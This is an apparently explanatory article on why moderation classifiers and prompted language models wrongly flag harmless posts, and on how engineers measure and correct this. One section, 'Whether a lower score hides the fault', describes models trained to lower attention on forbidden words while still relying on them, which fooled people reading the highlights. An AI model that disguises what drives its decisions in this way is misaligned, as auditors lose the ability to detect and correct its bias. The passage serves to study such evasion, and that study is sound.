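| A slur | 10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| "Muslim" | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| "you" | 600 | 0.05 | 30 |

The slur has the highest average score, and "you" has the highest total. The average shows how strongly a word affects the classifier when it appears, and the total shows how much it contributes across the whole collection. Common words can matter in real classifiers too. *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020) describes a word-weight model in which "you" had about the same weight as "bastard", possibly because people often put "you" in the same sentence as an insult.

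For wrong flags, the useful comparison is between a word's average score in wrongly flagged posts and its average in harmless posts that passed. But an average can hide a pattern. If "kill" raises the score by 0.3 in half of the posts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, its average is zero. According to *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), how to use explanations of single posts to find a classifier's systematic biases is still an open question.

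Engineers can pool a language model's written reasons in the same way, but the pooled list may reflect the prompt more than the posts. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models repeated the wording of the definitions. "Reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in their reasons for calling one slur derogatory, though it had not been among the leading terms before.

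### Testing a concept instead of a word

Word scores also cannot show how a classifier uses something that no single word carries, such as whether a sentence is favourable. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested this on a version of Detoxify that its makers had trained to be less biased:

1. Fill the sentence "They are ___" with 100 adjectives of one kind, for example very negative ones.
2. Take the list of numbers with which the classifier represents each sentence, and average 50 randomly chosen lists. The result, *v*, is a direction that stands for the concept.
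3. For each of 1,000 random tweets, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the score for toxicity.
4. Record the share of tweets for which it would, and repeat with 100 different selections of sentences.

If *r* is the classifier's representation of a tweet and *h* is the last part of the classifier, which turns *r* into a score, then

sensitivity = share of tweets for which ∇h(r) · v > 0

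The sensitivity to very negative adjectives was 0.87, to moderately negative ones 0.47, and to neutral and positive ones zero, as one would want. The researchers then replaced "They" with the name of a group. For "women", the pattern stayed much the same. For "gay people", "Black people" and "Muslims", the sensitivity remained high even when the adjectives were positive, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would tend to make it look more toxic. For "disabled people", the classifier did not react even to negative adjectives, so it might miss abuse.

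The measure counts the tweets whose scores would rise, even slightly, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong flags to expect. Adding the sentence to real posts and rescoring them would give that estimate. The researchers also used only one sentence pattern, and the method needs access to the classifier's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial language models.

### Wrong flags without an offensive word

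Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, studied flags on comments that may contain no suspicious words. They asked GPT-4o whether comments that people had labelled harmless were toxic, and used a smaller model to separate the comments containing insults, slurs or profanity from the rest.

| Collection | Wrongly flagged, with offensive terms | Wrongly flagged, without | Share of wrong flags without offensive terms |
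|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues report that roughly half of wrong flags are on comments without offensive terms. Across all three collections, the share is 42%. It falls to 24% when GPT-4o rates toxicity from 1 to 5 and only ratings of 4 or 5 count as flags. A harmless comment is far more likely to be flagged if it contains an offensive term, but most harmless comments contain none, so even a low error rate among them produces many wrong flags.

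The 73% for IsHate is probably too high. Its annotators looked for hate speech, but the prompt was about toxicity, and an insult to an individual can be toxic without being hateful. Some of the flags counted as wrong may therefore be right. If so, comments without offensive terms make up a larger share of the real mistakes.

The researchers next asked GPT models to explain such flags and got template answers. For "Can you read?", the explanation was that the commenter probably meant to belittle somebody's understanding. But the researchers had already told the model in the prompt that the comment was toxic, which encouraged this kind of answer.

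They then tried an indirect approach, asking each model who was most likely to have written a comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described somebody in a heated online debate. They used a program to measure whether each scene was closer in meaning to a topic than the original comment was, and compared the results for wrongly flagged comments with those for harmless comments that the model had passed. Scenes for wrongly flagged comments leaned more towards debate, conspiracy and politics, and the contrast was strongest for GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model generates each scene separately from the flag and that the scene may have played no part in it.

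In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether topics affect decisions. They put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", in front of 5,000 harmless comments and counted the wrong flags.

| Speaker and topic in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, about something | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
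| A colleague, about the workplace | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A politician, about politics | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A Democrat, about politics | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican, about politics | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

Naming a Republican instead of "someone" raised the number of wrong flags from 49 to 107 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but added only eight with GPT-4 Turbo. The comments stayed the same, so the introduction must have caused the difference, but the introductions differed in both speaker and topic. The effects are also small compared with that of an offensive term.

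All of these models are old by 2026 standards. Wang and Song's results suggest that current models make far fewer mistakes on simple sentences, but HateCheck does not vary the topic of discussion, so it cannot show whether the associations remain.

Word highlights are of little use for explaining wrong flags like GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgment that the comment "Yes you are." was toxic. A reviewer would learn nothing about the model's associations from seeing any of the three words highlighted. Averaging highlights over many posts would not help much either, since all three words are common in every kind of comment. To find the association behind such a flag, an engineer has to keep the comment fixed, change the topic or the speaker around it, and count how many decisions change.

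## Correcting the classifier after errors are found

If words like "Muslim" or "black" cause wrong flags, an engineer can hide them from the classifier. Kennedy and colleagues tried this in 2020 with their word-weight model, deleting random selections of the 25 identity terms. The model flagged fewer *New York Times* articles but also became worse at detecting hate speech. Deletion turns "I hate women" into "I hate", so the classifier can no longer tell whom the post attacks. Kennedy and colleagues then developed a repair that leaves the words in the text and changes how the classifier learns from them.

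### A penalty on identity terms

A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that is high when its scores disagree with the labels. Kennedy and colleagues added a second term:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ [φ(w)]²

The sum covers the identity terms in a training post, φ(w) is the Sampling and Occlusion score of the term *w*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "black" has a score of 2, it adds 4 to the loss when α is 1.0 and 0.4 when α is 0.1. Because the score is squared, halving it cuts the penalty to a quarter. Negative scores also add to the loss, so the classifier is penalised for treating "black" as a sign that a post is harmless.

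Sampling and Occlusion measures a word's effect among many neighbouring words, so the penalty mainly targets the word's effect regardless of context. The classifier can still learn that "hate" followed by "women" is worse than "hate" followed by "oranges". The penalty should make an identity term less sufficient for a flag while still allowing it to be necessary for one.

A penalty on ordinary occlusion scores is cruder because these scores measure the word's effect among its actual neighbours. The penalty therefore also discourages the classifier from using "women" in "I hate women". The table compares the repairs for BERT. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

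| Version of BERT | *Times* articles left unflagged | F1 on Gab posts | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 77.8% (4.8) | 67.9 (3.1) | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 89.8% (3.8) | 63.4 (3.1) | 67.6% | 60.1% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 89.4% (4.3) | 64.1 (3.2) | 60.6% | 69.7% |
| Sampling and Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 83.2% (5.0) | 69.5 (1.3) | 70.2% | 69.0% |
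| Sampling and Occlusion penalty, α = 1.0 | 90.1% (2.6) | 66.7 (2.5) | 64.3% | 69.4% |

With the stronger penalty, wrong flags fell from about 22% of the 12,500 articles to 10%, or from roughly 2,800 to 1,200. That drop is much too large to be chance. Deletion did equally well on the articles but missed more hate speech on Gab. The two methods differed by 0.3 points on the articles, which is too small to be meaningful given the spread between runs.

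With the stronger penalty, BERT's precision on Gab was lower than before the repair, which can't be seen from the F1 scores. The averages imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 107 of the 1,214 harmless Gab test posts before the repair and about 143 after it. The repair therefore removed wrong flags on news articles but added some on the kind of post the classifier was trained to judge. With the weaker penalty (α = 0.1), the number of wrong flags on Gab was almost unchanged at about 109, while the share of articles wrongly flagged fell to 17%, so a site resembling Gab would probably do better with this setting.

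Changes in the word scores suggest where the new mistakes came from. In the ranking of words by average score, "muslim" fell 1,855 places. "Muhammad" fell 635 places although it was not among the 25 terms, so the penalty also affected related words. "Poisoned" and "blamed" rose, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context of identity terms. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection to hate, rose 5,606 places into the top twenty.

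Kennedy and colleagues only assumed that the test articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. They also selected the articles using the same 25 terms that they penalised, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier treats groups outside that list, such as Sikhs, any better.

### Repeating the experiment

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran much of the work with the original code. Their scores on Gab were all lower than the original ones. With α at 0.1, the penalty raised the share of articles left unflagged from 70.5% to 74.6% and F1 from 60.1 to 64.2. Both gains are in the same direction as the original ones but are smaller than the spread between runs. They did not test α = 1.0 on Gab, so their results cannot be used to check the 90.1% figure.

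Purohit and colleagues tested the repair on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and found that the share of articles left unflagged fell slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%. Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4%. Unrepaired BERT wrongly flagged few articles in this test, which left little room for improvement.

The reproduction's conclusions don't match its figures. Purohit and colleagues write that they could not confirm the claim that the penalty mainly improves recall compared with deletion, but in their results recall on Gab was 66% with the penalty and 56% with deletion. They also count the Stormfront claim as confirmed, despite the fall. The figures are better evidence than the conclusions, and they support a modest benefit on Gab and none on Stormfront.

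### Changing the training data

An engineer can also correct the classifier's training data. In Borkan and colleagues' data, about 280 of every 1,000 comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The engineer would have to add 2,500 harmless comments mentioning these groups for every 1,000 already there to lower their share of toxic comments to 8%, so that the mention itself no longer predicts toxicity.

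Another method copies each training post and swaps the group's name, so that the same sentence appears with the same label for every group. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on BERT. Before the correction, replacing one racial group's name with another's changed the classifier's probability by 3.2 percentage points on average. Swapping names in the training posts reduced this to 0.5 points, but the gap in false positive rates between racial groups grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points. Balancing toxic and harmless examples within each group narrowed this gap for religion from 5.8 to 3.1 points, but widened it for race and gender.

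Both results can be true because real posts about different groups differ in more than the group's name. A classifier that ignores the name may still react to topics, slang or dialect that are more common in posts about one group. An engineer who measured only the effect of swapping names would think the repair had succeeded.

With *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) automated the search for words to remove. The system uses integrated gradients to find the 400 words that contribute most when a classifier labels text as toxic, asks GPT-3.5 which of them refer to a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and alters the training data accordingly. They applied it to Detoxify, which had given "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged" a toxicity score of 0.88.

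| Change to the training comments | Protected words in the top 400 | Of these, not there before | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | – | 81.5 |
| Drop every comment containing a protected word | 37 | 21 | 81.6 |
| Delete only the words | 40 | 19 | 82.8 |
| Replace each word with a broader term | 51 | 19 | 81.2 |
| Replace each word with a similar one | 56 | 20 | 81.2 |
| Add five copies with similar words | 80 | 30 | 78.3 |

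Deleting the words more than halved the number of protected words in the list without lowering F1. But about half of the protected words that remained were new to the list, so one set of identity terms had partly replaced another. An engineer would have to repeat the search after each round of retraining. Greco and colleagues noticed fewer wrong flags after deletion, but the number of protected words in the list doesn't measure the number of wrong flags. GPT-3.5 also labelled more words as protected than two human experts did, who counted only 72 and 66 among the original 400.

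Many teams now use a language model to label new training data, which can reintroduce the errors they are trying to correct. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to find hate speech in TikTok comments. The language model labelled too many comments about border control as hateful. For classifiers trained on its labels, the topic's share of wrong flags was four to five times its share of the test comments, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments concerned border control, so these ratios are rough, and leaving the topic out hardly changed the overall F1.

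### Whether a lower score hides the fault

A classifier trained to have low attribution scores for identity terms might learn to lower the scores while still using the words. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that this can happen with attention weights, by training models to assign little weight to forbidden words. The models still relied on those words and lost little accuracy. People who saw the resulting highlights believed that a model biased against gender minorities was not using gender.

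The same thing can happen unintentionally. Some researchers train classifiers on passages that people have marked, adding a penalty when the attribution scores disagree with the marks. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tested this on film reviews. Training the attention weights in the top layer of BERT-like models to match the marks raised agreement from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. But agreement measured with another attribution method, which takes the whole network into account, went from 58.5 to 58.4, so the training had changed the highlight but hardly changed how the classifier used words.

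Forcing close agreement on scores that span all the layers produced a real change. The scores from other attribution methods changed too, but F1 on new reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1. Marked passages might help more in moderation, where a slur often decides the label, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that better-looking highlights mean fewer wrong flags.

Kennedy and colleagues' penalty is harder to evade because they calculate the scores by changing the text and observing the classifier's output, so moving attention from one layer to another wouldn't lower them. However, the penalty can still miss a word's influence because φ(w) is an average over sampled neighbours and is squared only after averaging. If "black" strongly raises the classifier's score next to some words and lowers it next to others, the effects cancel and the penalty is small.

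An engineer can look for hidden reliance on a group's name with a method that the training did not target. Wang and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained with similar penalties. Attention scores became much worse at identifying decisions that depended on a group's name, especially when the penalty had used attention, but occlusion and the overall size of the gradient remained useful. When the researchers used word scores to pick the fairest of several classifiers, no method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping group names in a few hundred posts and measuring the change in output.

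Fresh test sets are therefore a better way to answer the objection than another set of highlights, because they measure the classifier's decisions directly. Kennedy and colleagues used the *Times* articles this way, and the drop in wrong flags shows that the penalty changed the classifier's decisions as well as its attribution scores. A stricter test would add group names that the penalty did not cover and harmless posts from the platform itself. If the classifier flags 10% of 1,000 such posts, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

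The test also needs posts that break the rule. Wang and Song found that changing only the group's name reversed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4 Preview and on 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A repair that removed all wrong flags on "Muslim" by making the classifier ignore the word could also make it miss more hateful posts.

### Rewriting the policy prompt

An engineer can try to correct a prompted language model by editing the policy in its prompt. If the model flags "A man on the bus called me a stupid cow", the engineer might add that "called me" usually introduces a quotation. The change takes a minute, but it may also let through "Everyone who met you called me to say you're a stupid cow".

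*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, points out that a large labelled dataset reduces the effect of individual misunderstandings, while a prompt has to express every nuance. The model may also react to features of the prompt unrelated to the policy. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured this on several small models. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one test from 97% to 49%. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut it to 33%. For Gemma-2-9B on another test, the same swap cut the false-alarm rate from 26% to 4% but raised the miss rate from 6% to 46%.

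An engineer who edited the policy and saw the second result might think the model was now applying the rule more accurately, when it was only flagging less overall. Counting missed violations as well as wrong flags would reveal this.

The effect of an edit also depends on the model. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested prompts meant to stop language models from flagging genuine entertainment news as fake. The best prompt told the model to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news. With this prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer wrong flags and showed no sign of missing more fake articles. For GPT-5.2, the prompt corrected 3 of 33 wrong flags but introduced 7 new ones.

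The DeepSeek test included a control that any test of such a repair needs. The researchers first reran the *original* prompt on 249 articles that the model had wrongly flagged, and it flagged only 155 of them again, so 94 errors disappeared without any repair. If they had compared the new prompt's results with the old list of errors, they might have credited the new prompt with correcting all 94.

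Prompts can also narrow the differences in false positive rates between groups. When Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to be fair, its total gap between Christians, Muslims and Jews fell from 21.1 to 4.7 points, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt instead left the gap at 19.3 points and widened the gap for race. A smaller gap doesn't always mean fewer wrong flags, because a model could close it by wrongly flagging every group equally often.

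More detailed policies generally seem to help. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), policies that a program drafted from web research raised average F1 from 75.2 to 79.2 with one model and from 81.0 to 83.1 with another. The gains were largest for loosely defined categories such as harassment. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that with a more detailed policy, models flagged posts from the social network Bluesky more cautiously and more like human annotators.

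*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that such prompts are still too unstable to rely on without thorough testing, partly because a general chatbot gives other instructions priority over the platform's policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data, offers a procedure that a moderation team could copy:

1. Write a first policy using one set of examples.
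2. Run it on a second set and sort the mistakes by type.
3. Edit the policy to address them, then run the second set again to check that nothing else got worse.
4. Stop when two edits in a row bring an improvement of less than 1%.
5. Freeze the policy and test it once on examples that nobody has used before.

The last step matters because repeated editing fits the policy to the second set, and the score on that set then overstates how well the policy works. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) concentrates on the third step. Users of its tool explain each mistake and label similar cases that the tool generates, and the tool adds them all to a growing test set. In a study with 16 people, those who used it wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets than those who used a simpler tool. For the post about the bus, the similar cases could include real quotations and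 insults disguised as quotations.

Even if the policy stays the same, the classifier needs retesting because the posts and the model behind the interface can change. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a language model that labels posts to estimate how common violations are. The team uses its estimates only after the model does well enough on posts labelled by policy experts, and repeats this check with new posts to detect drift.

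*Case as Judge* describes a system that stores past cases with their labels and classifies each new post by a vote among the cases similar enough to it. The team corrects a mistake by changing the label of a stored case, without editing any prompts, and the change affects only posts resembling that case. The similarity measure is probably the main weakness, because a quoted insult and a direct one use nearly the same words.

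### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold requires no training and no new policy, but it works badly if the classifier ranks posts in the wrong order. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) recall in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that when they tried a toxicity classifier on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised too many wrong flags. On a collection of Reddit comments, even a threshold of 0.93 gave a precision of only 58%.

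A separate threshold for the affected texts may work better. The first version of Perspective ranked toxic sentences containing "homosexual" above harmless ones containing it 98% of the time, so a higher threshold for sentences with that word would have removed many wrong flags and missed little abuse. However, people who learned of the higher threshold could add the word to an insult to avoid a flag.

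### Rules for when to trust the classifier

Conditional delegation lets people decide in advance which of the classifier's flags a platform should act on. In Lai and colleagues' version, people write rules to trust the classifier when it labels a comment toxic and the comment contains a particular word. Reviewers or another program deal with everything else.

Suppose such rules cover 6,000 of the 28,800 flags in the earlier example, and 80% of those 6,000 are right. The platform acts on all 6,000 automatically and makes 1,200 mistakes. Reviewers save 30 hours, but only 18% of the 22,800 flags left for them are right, down from 31%. They would have to stay alert while reading mostly harmless posts.

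The researchers recruited 240 online workers and trained a classifier on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half of the workers wrote rules for new Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, on which the classifier was much less accurate. Everyone could search the comments for a word and had to submit at least ten rules. They earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules caught and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones. There were four versions of the tool:

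- the classifier's verdict on each comment
- the verdict with highlights
- the verdict with highlights and a list of the 15 words the classifier used most
- no classifier, so that a rule reported every comment containing the word

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* reports that the rules made the classifier's flags significantly more precise on both sites. On Wikipedia, they were also more precise than the word rules people wrote without a classifier. On Reddit, the two kinds of rule were about equally precise on average, so people could not compensate for a classifier unsuited to the site.

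Some of the best rules for when to trust the classifier were based on harmless words. Trusting it on Wikipedia comments that contain "you" worked well because it could usually distinguish personal attacks from ordinary replies. Reporting every comment that contains "you" would have been useless, since that would include the ordinary replies.

Highlights did not make the rules more precise. The list of 15 words helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than plain word rules. One likely reason is that people copied words from the list without checking them. For example, a common swear word near the top of the list worked well as a rule on Wikipedia, but people on Reddit often used it harmlessly.

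The workers spent only about ten minutes on the task and knew little about moderation. Moderators who know their own site could probably write better rules, and they could test each one against their past decisions before using it. They would have to retest the rules whenever engineers retrained the classifier, because a word that once marked reliable flags might no longer do so.
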